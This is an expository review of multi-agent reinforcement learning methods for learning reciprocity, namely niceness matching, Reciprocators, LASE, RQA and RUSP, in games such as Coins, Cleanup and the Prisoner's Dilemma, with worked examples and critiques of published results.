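Suppose this factor is 0.9 and the innovator takes wrong coins at steps 1 and 3. By step 5, the first counts for −0.9⁴, or about −0.66, and the second for −0.9², or −0.81, so the innovator's niceness is about −1.47. If the imitator has taken no wrong coins, its niceness is 0 and its intrinsic reward at step 5 is −1.47², or about −2.15. If it takes one at step 5, its niceness falls to −1 and the gap narrows to 0.47, so its intrinsic reward is about −0.22.

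The reward penalises an imitator for being either more or less cooperative than its partner. An imitator that always cooperated would lose intrinsic reward whenever the innovator defected.

The shrinking total also makes the imitator forgiving, because retaliation is worthwhile only for a limited time. Taking a wrong coin lowers the imitator's niceness by 1. If the innovator has taken a single coin, retaliating narrows the gap only while that coin still counts for more than half a point. After that, it widens the gap. With a factor of 0.9, the imitator has six steps to respond. Eccles and colleagues used 0.95 in all their experiments, which gives it 13. In their version of the game, a new coin of a given colour appears about every 17 steps, so the imitator will often have no coin to take in time after a single theft. Repeated thefts add up and give it longer to respond.

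The absolute size of these penalties matters little, because training rescales them in each batch of experience to keep their overall weight constant. An imitator that already matches well therefore still has an incentive to correct small differences. Eccles and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each game; for metric matching, it was 0.1 in Coins and Cleanup and 3 in Harvest.

In Cleanup, a player scores 1 for each piece of waste it removes. Harvest uses a cruder measure, in which a player who eats an apple scores the number of apples within two steps of it, up to 3. This favours picking from full patches over stripping sparse ones, but a player who eats from a full patch also counts as nicer than one who eats nothing.

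### Learning what counts as nice

In the second version, a neural network learns the measure. It estimates how much each of the innovator's actions helps or harms the imitator:

niceness of an action = Q(state, action) − V(state)

Here Q is the imitator's expected future reward given the innovator's situation and action, and V is the same expectation given the situation alone. The niceness of a whole history is the sum of the differences Q − V, with older ones discounted as before. The network learns from the innovator's states and actions and the imitator's rewards, so it doesn't need the innovator's rewards.

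The imitator scores its own behaviour by feeding its states and actions into the same network. The network estimates how much the imitator would have gained or lost if the innovator had acted that way towards it. The method assumes that the innovator gains or loses the same amount when the imitator acts that way.

Because V is the average of Q over the actions the innovator tends to take, the network measures niceness relative to the innovator's own habits. Suppose the innovator is next to one of the imitator's coins and only immediate rewards count. Taking the coin lowers the imitator's reward by 2. If the innovator takes such coins half the time, V is −1, so taking the coin has a niceness of −1 and leaving it has a niceness of +1. If the innovator always takes them, V is −2, so taking the coin has a niceness of 0. A perfectly accurate network would therefore give an innovator that habitually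 takes the imitator's coins an average niceness of 0, the same as one that habitually cooperates.

The intrinsic reward still encourages matching, because the network measures the imitator against the same baseline. If the innovator takes every coin, an imitator that left one alone would score +2 and be penalized for being too kind. But the network can estimate that score only if it has learned what leaving a coin is worth, and this innovator provides no examples of that.

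For this reason, Eccles and colleagues added a policy-imitation term. The network also estimates how likely the innovator is to take each action in a given state. Training penalizes the imitator when its own action probabilities differ from these estimates, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty is largest for actions that the innovator almost never takes, which are also the actions whose niceness the network estimates least reliably. Metric matching doesn't need this term, since a hand-coded score applies equally well to common and rare actions.

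### Results in the three games

In Coins, pairs with either kind of imitator earned more in total than two selfish agents, and the players collected a larger share of their own coins. During training, the imitator's pattern of coin collection closely followed the innovator's, and both became more cooperative. Neither kind of imitator reached near-perfect cooperation.

Eccles and colleagues also checked whether the network's niceness estimates were sensible. Over 100 episodes with fully trained agents, the average estimate was −0.35 when the innovator took one of the imitator's coins, −0.004 when it took a coin of its own colour and 0.007 when it picked up nothing. The network had therefore learned which pickups were harmful without any built-in information about what the colours meant. The estimated harm of 0.35 is much smaller than the actual loss of 2, probably because the imitator's expected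 reward has already fallen by the time the innovator reaches the coin. In the episode they examined in detail, the network also gave negative scores to steps towards the imitator's coins.

In Cleanup, groups that included imitators cleaned up far more waste and earned far more than groups of five selfish agents. Imitators using the learned measure ended up performing nearly as well as those using the hand-coded one, even though they had to discover during training that cleaning was helpful. In a typical episode with the learned measure, the innovator occasionally went to the river and several imitators joined it. The work remained fairly evenly divided.

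Improvement took longer in Harvest. Groups with imitators at first declined as selfish agents do, but they later recovered, and both their total reward and the sustainability of their harvesting rose above the selfish baseline. Metric matching did better than the network's learned measure and took less training. Even after training, groups using the learned measure came fairly close to exhausting the apples. Eccles and colleagues suggest that scarcity may help the network learn, because taking an apple affects everyone else more when few are left.

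### Were the imitators reciprocating?

Policy imitation could also explain the higher group rewards, since imitators might clean simply because the innovator does. To test this, Eccles and colleagues removed parts of the imitator in Cleanup. Groups with only policy imitation did no better than selfish ones. Groups with only the niceness reward sometimes cooperated, but their results varied more between training runs. Cooperation therefore depended on the niceness reward, and policy imitation made it more reliable.

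In another experiment, the researchers took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators, placed several copies of it together and let them continue training. Cleaning and group reward soon fell because the imitators that had made cooperation worthwhile were gone.

Both experiments provide only indirect evidence of reciprocity. For a more direct test, Eccles and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agents' actions from recordings of Cleanup. For each pair of agents, this network uses a list of numbers to predict how one will respond to the other. The overall magnitude of those numbers serves as a measure of influence.

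| Group | Innovator on imitator | Imitator on innovator | Imitator on imitator | Innovator on innovator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five selfish agents | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Metric matching | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| Niceness network | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |

With metric matching, the innovator's influence on the imitators is more than three times the level among selfish agents. With the learned measure, it is only 0.35 against 0.27, although Eccles and colleagues describe the innovator's influence as strongly exceeding the baseline in general. The gap is larger within the same groups, where the innovator influenced the imitators about 60 per cent more than the imitators influenced one another. These values come without error bars, and they don't establish reciprocity, because an imitator that cleaned less whenever the innovator cleaned more would also be under its influence.

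Eccles and colleagues did not report how a trained imitator behaves with a partner that always cleans and with one that never does. That comparison would have been more informative, and without it the size of the imitator's response is unknown. The evidence for reciprocity is good for imitators that match a metric and weaker for those that use the learned network.

### Comparison with amTFT

Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that amTFT does better in Coins, where it produces almost perfect cooperation. They give no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game themselves. They attribute amTFT's advantage to its clearer responses. An innovator that defects against amTFT soon faces a fully selfish policy, which gives its learning algorithm a strong signal. An imitator adjusts gradually to a fading record of past behaviour, so the innovator may find it harder to connect a theft with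 its consequences. The imitator also has limited time to retaliate after a single theft, which could make the connection even harder to learn.

The imitator's own learning may also matter. In Coins, amTFT's strategy was fixed while a selfish agent learned to cooperate with it. The innovator, however, has to learn from an imitator that is still learning and may not reciprocate at all early in training. The published results don't separate this effect from a lack of clarity. Freezing a trained imitator and pairing it with a new selfish learner would be one way to do so.

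The argument for niceness matching is that it suits games where amTFT is difficult to use. An imitator learns to measure niceness from ordinary play, so it doesn't need amTFT's simulator. amTFT also judges the partner against a single cooperative policy, but larger groups may have several. In Cleanup, for example, the group earns the most when some agents clean while others eat, but that goal doesn't determine which agents should clean. Imitators instead learn to work with the partners they train with.

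Eccles and colleagues also argue that switching between two policies makes it hard to match intermediate levels of cooperation. This is true of amTFT, but Wang and colleagues had already built a policy-based agent that can vary how strongly it responds.

*The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the work, describes how to make reciprocity both clear and scalable as an open question. It proposes two ideas but tests neither. The first is to combine a learned measure of niceness with a rule that switches sharply between policies. The second is to have imitators match the highest and lowest recent values of niceness instead of a fading total, which would make their responses more extreme.

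### How general is a learned measure?

The imitator judges its own actions with a niceness network trained on the innovator's actions, so the two must have the same possible actions, see the same thing in the same situation and receive the same payoffs. A network that has learned how a seller's prices affect a buyer, for example, cannot estimate how the buyer's late payments affect the seller. Eccles and colleagues accept that the method does not apply to asymmetric games, so their claim that the network can be applied to "any multi-agent reinforcement learning environment with no prior knowledge required" is too strong.

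Even Coins needed an adjustment, because a red coin means something different to the red player and the blue player. Eccles and colleagues swapped the colours in the innovator's observations to make the two roles look alike, which required knowing in advance how the roles corresponded. Metric matching can handle unequal roles if the designer writes a suitable score for each, but the designer must then know what cooperation looks like in both.

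The network also needs the innovator's states and actions during training. In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent sees only part of the map, so the intrinsic reward can depend on things the imitator did not see. Eccles and colleagues defend this requirement by citing evidence that the human brain automatically infers what others perceive and do, but they leave building this ability into imitators to future work.

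*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent called LASE. LASE uses its own view of the game to estimate what its partner sees, then predicts the partner's action from that estimate. Like the niceness network, it compares how valuable the partner's action was to it with the value it expected. It uses the result to decide what share of its own reward to give the partner.

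Suppose LASE has one partner, whose actions are worth between 4 and 10 to LASE, and LASE expects an average of 6. If the partner takes the best action, LASE gives it (10 − 6) / (10 − 4), or two thirds, of its own reward. If the partner takes the worst, the formula gives a negative number, which LASE replaces with zero, so LASE can withhold a gift but can't use gifting to penalize the partner. The partner also gets nothing for its best action if LASE had predicted that action with certainty, because the action is then no better than expected. Kong and colleagues derived equations for how two such agents learn, and in simulations based on these equations, the agents ended up cooperating more than half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. LASE no longer needs the partner's observations, but it still needs to see the partner's actions and have a way to transfer reward.

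*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also has agents judge others' situations by their own rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same predictor to estimate the rewards of others. The agents use these estimates to care about others' welfare or about inequality rather than to reciprocate, but the method has similar requirements. Agents need access to one another's observations and actions during training, and the estimates match others' true rewards only if everyone has the same reward function. When reward functions differ, an agent instead estimates what it would have earned in the other's place.

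An agent that spends all its time cleaning may stop eating apples and so lose the experience it needs to estimate what an apple is worth to someone else. Mohamed and colleagues addressed this by replaying the agent's past rewarded experiences during training. In Cleanup, their best agents did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In a version of Harvest, where the agents' estimates were weakest, agents that could see the true rewards earned more as a group.

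### Making free-riding cost more than generosity

Niceness matching penalizes a shortfall and an excess of kindness equally. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Cleanup with agents and human players, penalizes a shortfall more heavily. Its reward, first used in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), compares how much an agent has recently cleaned with the group average. An agent loses about 2.7 points for each unit below the average and only about 0.18 for each unit above it. The penalties are proportional to the gap instead of its square, and all five agents have the same motive, so no selfish innovator leads them.

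The asymmetry between the penalties matters when nobody is cleaning yet. Suppose one of the five agents starts cleaning and reaches a level of 1 while the others remain at 0, so the average is 0.2. If the penalty were 1 point per unit for both excess and shortfall, the cleaner would lose 0.8 and each of the others 0.2, so the cleaner would have the strongest reason to change. With the unequal penalties, the cleaner loses about 0.14 and each of the others 0.54, so the pressure to change falls mainly on the agents that are not cleaning.

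This reward gives an agent little intrinsic reason to stop cleaning when others free-ride, but the agent already has an incentive to stop because it can't collect apples while it is at the river. A designer may therefore need to do more to encourage kindness than to encourage retaliation, at least in Cleanup.

Hughes and colleagues compared groups in which players could identify each other and track how much each had cleaned to groups in which the other players looked alike. The study had 120 human participants and trained 120 agents for each condition. Both humans and agents cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable, and both tended to take turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. The agents' behaviour is less surprising than the humans', because the agents' intrinsic reward depended on records of cleaning, and the anonymous condition added heavy noise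 to those records.

They argue that anonymity should not affect niceness matching, because an imitator responds to other players' niceness rather than their identity. This argument does not quite fit the original design, in which each imitator had to match one particular player out of four. If the players all looked the same, an imitator would have trouble telling whether the agent walking to the river was the innovator or another imitator.

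*Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023), revises the measure to account for intentions. It estimates a partner's intention by comparing the current state of the game with the state that would probably have followed a different action. It then multiplies this estimate by the difference between the two agents' rewards to calculate the partner's kindness. An agent that earns more than its partner because of the partner's kindness receives a lower reward in training. This method separates deliberate help from good luck more explicitly than a hand-coded count does, but the agent must know what its partner earned, a requirement that niceness matching was designed to avoid.

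## What happens when an agent is rewarded for repaying its partner's influence?

Niceness matching rewards an agent for being as cooperative as its partner. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) instead reward an agent, which they call a Reciprocator, for helping partners that have helped it and harming partners that have harmed it. The aim is opponent shaping, which means influencing what a partner learns to do. A partner whose reward rises after it helps and falls after it does harm should become more helpful under an ordinary learning algorithm.

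### Influence and the running balance

A Reciprocator measures how much one player's action changes the other's expected future reward:

influence of A on B = Q_B(state, both actions) − average of Q_B over A's possible actions

The average is a counterfactual baseline that keeps B's action fixed and weights each of A's possible actions by how likely A was to choose it. A's action therefore has positive influence if it is better for B than what A would usually have done.

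Eccles and colleagues' niceness network makes a similar comparison, but it measures both players' actions by their effect on the imitator. A Reciprocator estimates influence separately in each direction, so in principle the two players can have different actions and payoffs. Unlike the niceness network, however, it needs access to the partner's rewards.

The agent then keeps a running balance with its partner, an idea that Zhou and colleagues took from amTFT's debit:

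new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the partner

A positive balance means that the agent owes its partner something. Subtracting the agent's own influence lets it pay off a debt, so that one favour or injury need not be repaid forever. The intrinsic reward at each step is

intrinsic reward = old balance × agent's present influence on the partner

The product is positive when its two factors have the same sign, so the agent earns intrinsic reward by helping a partner it owes and by harming one that owes it.

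### A worked example

In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating gives the other player 4 more than defecting does. If we ignore effects on later rounds, a player that cooperates with probability p has an influence of 4(1 − p) on the other when it cooperates and −4p when it defects. If p is 0.5, these are +2 and −2. If the balance starts at zero and both players cooperate with probability 0.5, one round leads to the following incentives.

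| Agent's move | Partner's move | New balance | Intrinsic reward for cooperating next | Intrinsic reward for defecting next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −4 | −8 | 8 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After defecting on a cooperator, the agent has a balance of 2 − (−2) = 4. Cooperating next then gives it an intrinsic reward of 4 × 2 = 8, while defecting gives it −8. Defecting adds only 2 to its reward from the game, so the agent has a strong incentive to cooperate.

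If the partner defected, the agent gains by punishing it. The agent stops gaining from punishment once the partner cooperates while the agent is defecting, because that round adds 2 + 2 to the balance and brings it from −4 back to zero. The partner can therefore end the punishment by cooperating, whereas amTFT punishes for a fixed term that cooperating cannot shorten.

As long as the baselines stay at 0.5, the formula also lets an agent do better by exploiting its partner first and repaying it afterwards than by cooperating from the start. When both players make the same move, their influences cancel and the balance doesn't change. Two players who have always cooperated therefore have a balance of zero and earn no intrinsic reward for continuing. An agent that defects once on a steady cooperator and then cooperates earns 8 in every later round, because the partner's continued cooperation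 keeps the debt from shrinking.

### Why the baselines change slowly

Baselines start at 0.5 but soon shift to reflect what each player usually does. If the partner switches to always defecting, its p falls to 0, and so does the measured influence of each defection. If the baseline followed the partner immediately, the agent would treat a habitual defector as harmless after one batch of training. Zhou and colleagues therefore update the baselines periodically, using stored experience that can cover several earlier batches. The agent keeps judging the partner against its former behaviour for a while, which makes the baseline harder to manipulate.

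Slow updates also make training more stable. The intrinsic reward depends on both players' policies, so it would otherwise shift whenever either policy changed. When the baselines hardly change, a standard policy-gradient algorithm can treat the intrinsic reward like an ordinary reward from the game.

The delay only postpones the problem. Once a partner cooperates 95 per cent of the time and the baseline has caught up, further cooperation has an influence of only 0.2, while a defection has an influence of −3.8. Zhou and colleagues present a representative run against a naive learner in which the Reciprocator's level of cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. They attribute the swings to a cycle. The Reciprocator first learns a strategy like tit-for-tat, and the naive learner becomes steadily more cooperative. Its behaviour is then predictable, so its measured influence shrinks, the game's own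 reward dominates, and the Reciprocator begins to exploit the naive learner. Exploitation makes the intrinsic reward negative and drives the naive learner back towards defection, which makes its behaviour informative again. The Reciprocator then returns to cooperation.

This explanation fits their data, since the Reciprocator's cooperation rose when the intrinsic reward was positive and fell when it was negative. It also suggests that prolonged training with a fixed partner would weaken reciprocity. Once the baselines are accurate, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector both have an influence of zero, because neither departs from its baseline. The intrinsic reward then gives the agent no reason to treat them differently, and the game's own reward favours defecting against both. An agent frozen earlier in training might still have a high partner contrast. Zhou and colleagues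 did not measure this, because they were interested in what happens while both players are learning.

### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Zhou and colleagues used the same dilemma with payoffs on a different scale. Mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. In their round robin, the players learned from exact expected payoffs instead of sampled games. Besides naive learners, the Reciprocator faced three more elaborate methods: LOLA, which accounts for the partner's next learning step; M-MAML, which learns a starting policy that suits later learning by both players; and M-FOS, which uses many complete training runs to learn how to steer a partner.

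| Partner | Reciprocator's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |

All five pairings came close to full cooperation. The result with the naive learner is the most impressive, because two naive learners playing each other earned only −1.98 each, and no other method brought a naive learner to stable, even-handed cooperation. The naive learner earned −1.52 against LOLA and −1.88 against M-FOS, which earned −0.65 itself.

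M-FOS also did slightly better than the Reciprocator when the two met. Its own score averaged about −0.89 over all five pairings, compared with −1.05 for the Reciprocator. However, M-FOS needs thousands of parallel training runs against partners that can be reset to their untrained state, which is rarely possible when the partner belongs to someone else.

### Results in Coins

A naive learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to favour coins of its own colour about as strongly as one paired with M-FOS. It also kept collecting coins at a near-optimal pace, whereas M-FOS made its partner collect far fewer. Steering a partner towards harmless coins is better evidence of reciprocity than making it collect less.

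The Reciprocator reached this point after 32,000 steps, compared with 512,000 for M-FOS. These figures seem to count steps in only one of the 2,048 games that ran in parallel, so the Reciprocator's total would be about 66 million steps. That is sample-efficient compared with M-FOS, but still a large amount of experience.

Two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own coins and earned about 8 per 32 steps on average. Zhou and colleagues compare this with a reported figure of about 2 for a version of LOLA that has to estimate its partner's policy. The Reciprocators learned independently, so their cooperation did not depend on sharing a network.

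### An independent test

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) entered the Reciprocator in tournaments against their own method and several others. They first checked whether they could reproduce each method's published results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they reproduced the Reciprocator's results with its released code but not with the formula printed in its paper. The formula above may therefore differ in some important way from the agent that produced the results. Lee and colleagues also reported that their reproduction in Coins fell short of the published results.

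Each method's score is its average reward against the other entrants, rescaled so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1. The self-play scores use the same scale but come from separate games between two copies of a method.

| Game | Reciprocator against others | Reciprocator in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Chicken | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.00 | 0.00 |
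| Coins | 0.00 | 0.95 |

In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both do badly if neither does. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation earns both players the highest reward, but a player who cooperates alone does worst.

The self-play results mostly support Zhou and colleagues, but the results against other entrants do not. In Prisoner's Dilemma self-play, Lee and colleagues' own method was the only tournament entrant to score higher than the Reciprocator, although a version of M-FOS trained for self-play also did so outside the tournament. Against other entrants in the same game, a naive learner scored 0.15, almost the same as the Reciprocator, even though the Reciprocator had access to its partner's policy and payoffs and played 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Matrix-game players had only 50 matches of 20 rounds,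 and everything they earned while still learning counted, so a method that gives up reward to teach its partner had little time to earn it back. Even so, the claim that Reciprocators can draw cooperation from many kinds of learner now looks less secure than the claim that they cooperate with one another.

### Does the intrinsic reward change the game?

When both players are Reciprocators, both receive rewards that are not part of the game. They may be cooperating because the designer has replaced the dilemma with an easier game. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection themselves. To address it, they recorded the intrinsic reward of two Reciprocators in Coins and found that it soon fell to a negligible fraction of the total.

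By the end of training, the agents were not receiving intrinsic reward for cooperating, but their cooperation may still have depended on that reward, because a threat can work without being carried out. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have become certain to cooperate, so that their influences, balances and intrinsic rewards are all zero. If one now defects, its influence is −4, and the other's balance falls to −4. Retaliating also has an influence of −4, so it earns an intrinsic reward of (−4) × (−4) = 16. The prospect of retaliation may deter defection, even though neither player collects this reward while both cooperate.

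A more direct test would be to switch off the intrinsic reward after training and let the agents keep learning, much like Eccles and colleagues' experiment with innovators that had lost their imitators.

The experiments with naive learners answer the objection better. A naive learner receives only the game's reward, yet it still cooperated with a Reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma and collected more of its own coins in Coins. The designer changed only one player's reward, which anyone who builds an agent can do.

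### Weights and information

The designer also has to choose how much weight to give the intrinsic reward relative to the game's reward. Zhou and colleagues set this weight by hand, using 5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 for Coins. If the weight is too low, the agent behaves like a naive learner. If it is too high, the agent may keep reciprocating even when it loses more reward than later cooperation returns. The agent cannot correct this because it maximises its combined reward within an episode and does not track whether reciprocating now improves its partner's behaviour in later episodes. Zhou and colleagues leave automatic tuning to future work.

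The right weight for the intrinsic reward depends on the size of the payoffs as well as the structure of the game. Doubling every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged but doubles both the balance and the influence, so the intrinsic reward quadruples while the game's reward only doubles. A weight chosen for one set of payoffs may be wrong for another, which could have contributed to the uneven tournament results.

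*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses a related problem in agents that give one another incentives. It replaces fixed incentives with exchanges of reward differences, which scale in proportion to the game's payoffs. This method would need some adaptation for Reciprocators because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the payoffs.

Reciprocators also need to observe the full state of the game and every agent's actions and rewards during training. Like amTFT, they are therefore hard to use with partners that keep their payoffs private.

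### Repaying with gifts

LASE, from the previous section, also judges a partner against a baseline, but it repays the partner immediately with a share of its own reward and keeps no running balance. Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent in Cleanup with an agent that always cleaned, another that always tried to collect apples and a third that acted at random. LASE gave more to the cleaner than to the apple collector.

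In another experiment, one LASE agent trained with three naive learners. One naive learner took up cleaning in return for gifts from LASE, while LASE and the other two collected apples. When an agent trained to maximise the group's reward replaced LASE, it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing, although the group did about equally well.

Kong and colleagues also tested a baseline that does not adapt to the partner's habits, replacing LASE's predictions of its partners' actions with the assumption that every action was equally likely. Performance fell only slightly, but the agents became more generous. In Coins, the average share given away rose from 0.22 to 0.34. An adaptive baseline keeps LASE from rewarding help it already expects, but it also removes a Reciprocator's reason to keep rewarding a reliable partner.

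Gifts influence the partner more directly than a Reciprocator's intrinsic reward does, because they change the reward the partner receives. They change the partner's incentives without changing the total reward.

### Reciprocity without an extra reward

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) use neither gifts nor intrinsic rewards in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent, RQA, learns to predict its partner's response to each of its own possible actions. It then estimates what the outcome would be worth to the partner by swapping the two players' actions in its own Q-function. Adding this estimate to its own Q-value gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one.

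In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, suppose RQA predicts that its partner will cooperate, ignores later rounds and weights both players' payoffs equally. Under the cooperative policy, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and defecting 4 − 2 = 2. Under the hostile policy, cooperating is worth 2 − 2 = 0 and defecting 4 + 2 = 6. RQA doesn't need access to the partner's reward, but the swap assumes that both players have the same actions and that similar outcomes are good for both. The swap worked in Morri and colleagues' tests when the two players' payoffs differed in size but had the same order.

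A hand-written rule switches between the two policies much as amTFT's does, but it tracks RQA's losses instead of the partner's gains. It adds up how much worse the partner's actions have been for RQA than the actions RQA's own cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. Because the baseline is what a cooperator would do, a partner cannot make defection acceptable by defecting regularly. The drawback is that a designer has to set the rule's threshold and length of punishment, which makes this engineered reciprocity.

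Morri and colleagues tested RQA against a selfish agent trained with proximal policy optimization. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish agents together earned 2 per round out of a possible 6. When RQA lacked the switch, the selfish agent exploited it, earning 3.7 to RQA's 0.7. With the switch, the pair together earned 5.99, even when RQA was learning both of its policies while its partner was also learning.

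Punishment was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup. Total reward averaged 14 for two selfish agents, 16 for a selfish agent paired with the switching RQA, and 18 for one paired with an RQA that always played its cooperative policy. The ranges overlap across the five runs, so the order of the last two is uncertain. The switching agent tried to disable its partner about twice as often as the purely cooperative one. A disabled partner cannot clean the river, so punishment interfered with the coordination that this game mainly required.

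RQA handles only two players. In a larger group, helping or harming one player can also affect the agent's reputation, and so change how others treat it later. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), each agent estimates the others' policies from public observations. It then calculates how its actions and its public evaluations of others would affect its own future reward through its reputation. The agents get no added reward for reciprocating, so they have to reciprocate because the effect on their reputation increases their future reward.

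## Can a changed training environment produce reciprocity?

Randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), a training method Baker introduced in 2020, changes the training environment without adding a reward for reciprocating or a rule about when to punish. Agents receive random shares of one another's rewards, and none of them knows exactly how large the shares are. Baker expected that an agent unsure whether its partner was a friend would learn to go by the partner's behavior.

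### Random friends, seen through noise

At the start of each training episode, RUSP divides the agents into groups at random. For each agent, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every member of the agent's group, including the agent, and divides these numbers by their sum to get weights. The agent's training reward is the weighted sum of what the group's members earn in the game.

Two agents can be in the same group or in separate groups. Baker made every possible set of group sizes equally likely, so each agent keeps its own reward in about half of the two-agent episodes. In the other half, the weights might look like this.

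| | Weight on A's reward | Weight on B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4. It changes A's training reward by −2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 1.6, and B's by −2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = −0.8. So A gets a higher training reward by cooperating and B by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperating raises an agent's training reward only if its weight on the partner's payoff is above one third.

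Each agent sees only its own copy of this table, with random noise added to every entry, and is told how noisy each entry is. The noise levels are also random, between zero and a maximum that the designer sets, and they differ between the two agents.

Suppose A's copy is very noisy and shows its weight on B as 0.1. The true weight could be 0, in which case A should defect, or it could be well above a third. B's copy may be much more accurate, so B's behaviour is useful evidence about the true weight. Early in training, B is more likely to cooperate when the two share rewards than when they don't, so A does well to match B's choice.

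Once A follows B's lead, even an entirely selfish B would gain from cooperating, as it would against tit-for-tat. B loses 0.8 by cooperating, but if A cooperates in the next round as a result, B gains 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.8.

Baker tested the agents in the original selfish game, without reward sharing or noise. Each agent received an accurate table showing that it would keep its own reward. Cooperation in this test therefore can't come from agents being rewarded for each other's success. Earlier reward-sharing methods fixed the sharing weights for a whole population, so their agents had no selfish setting to return to.

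### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Baker's selfish agents had converged to mutual defection in this game. In results again averaged over ten runs, his RUSP agents came to cooperate with each other, and did so sooner when the maximum noise level was higher. Their partner contrast was also positive.

A NeurIPS referee of Baker's paper asked why cooperation survives when both agents know that they are selfish, and suggested an answer. An agent knows how noisy its own table is but not how noisy its partner's is. The partner may therefore still think that the two share rewards, which would make it worth cooperating with. Game theorists showed a similar effect in 1982 for a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, where rational players who would otherwise always defect will often cooperate if they think the other player might prefer cooperation. Baker also mentions informally that his agents generally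 did better in the selfish test when he told them their tables were highly uncertain, even though the tables were accurate. This fits the referee's suggestion, but Baker gives no figures.

Both test partners followed fixed policies, so the positive contrast does not show how soon the agents forgive or whether a partner would earn more by cooperating with them. Referees also objected that Baker had used a single set of payoffs and compared RUSP only with selfish training. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, two of the four referees considered the work groundbreaking and the other two thought it was not ready to publish. In the summary's own assessment, the method was simple and compelling, but its robustness was unclear.

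### Which parts of the training matter

Baker also changed parts of the method to see which ones reciprocity depended on.

| Training condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate noisy tables and separate noise levels (standard RUSP) | Cooperation in self-play, with clear reciprocity |
| Separate noisy tables, same noise levels | Cooperation in self-play, with weaker reciprocity |
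| Same noisy table and same noise levels | Mutual defection |
| Nearly equal sharing within groups, no noise | Reciprocity never emerged |
| No earlier versions of the policy as partners | Reciprocity emerged much less stably |

Uncertainty alone is not enough to produce reciprocity. If A and B have the same noisy table, A can learn nothing new about their relationship by watching B. When the tables differed but the noise levels were the same, the agents often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected.

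The result for equal sharing has a similar explanation. An agent that shares equally with one partner puts a weight of 0.5 on the partner's reward. This is above a third, so the agent always gains from cooperating. An agent on its own always gains from defecting, at least within the round. Without noise, the agent can read from its table which case it is in and ignore what its partner does. Under RUSP's usual random weights, one grouped agent in four has a weight below a third and gains from defecting against its own groupmate, so group membership predicts a partner's behavior less reliably.

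In this comparison, Baker used his low threshold for reciprocity, a single extra defection against the defector. The comparison is therefore good evidence about when agents begin to respond to their partners, but not about how strongly they respond.

Earlier versions of the policy matter because they add variety to the partners an agent meets. In the standard setup, each agent had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a version from earlier in training. Many of those versions presumably still defected, so the current agents kept meeting partners they should punish even after they had learned to cooperate with each other. Training against a mixed pool of strategies provides this variety more directly.

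In Cleanup and Harvest, RUSP agents earned far more as a group than selfish agents, and about as much as agents trained with other published methods. Uncertainty about the reward-sharing weights made no difference, as agents that shared random amounts of reward and knew the exact weights did just as well. Since the strongest reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on uncertainty, these gains may have come from a general habit of cooperating rather than from reciprocity. Baker reports no test of how the agents treated cooperative and uncooperative partners in either game.

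### Judging a partner by how it treats others

Reciprocity is easiest to define between two players. Morri and colleagues limited their agent RQA to two-player games partly because a defection can then have only one source and the punishment only one target. In a larger group, an agent has to remember who did what. It can also practise indirect reciprocity, treating a partner according to how that partner has treated others.

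Baker studied this in a game with three agents. In each round, two randomly chosen agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma while the third watched. Episodes lasted 20 rounds on average. Each agent had a random list of 16 numbers as its name for the episode, so agents could recognise each other within an episode but could not retaliate for what another had done in an earlier one.

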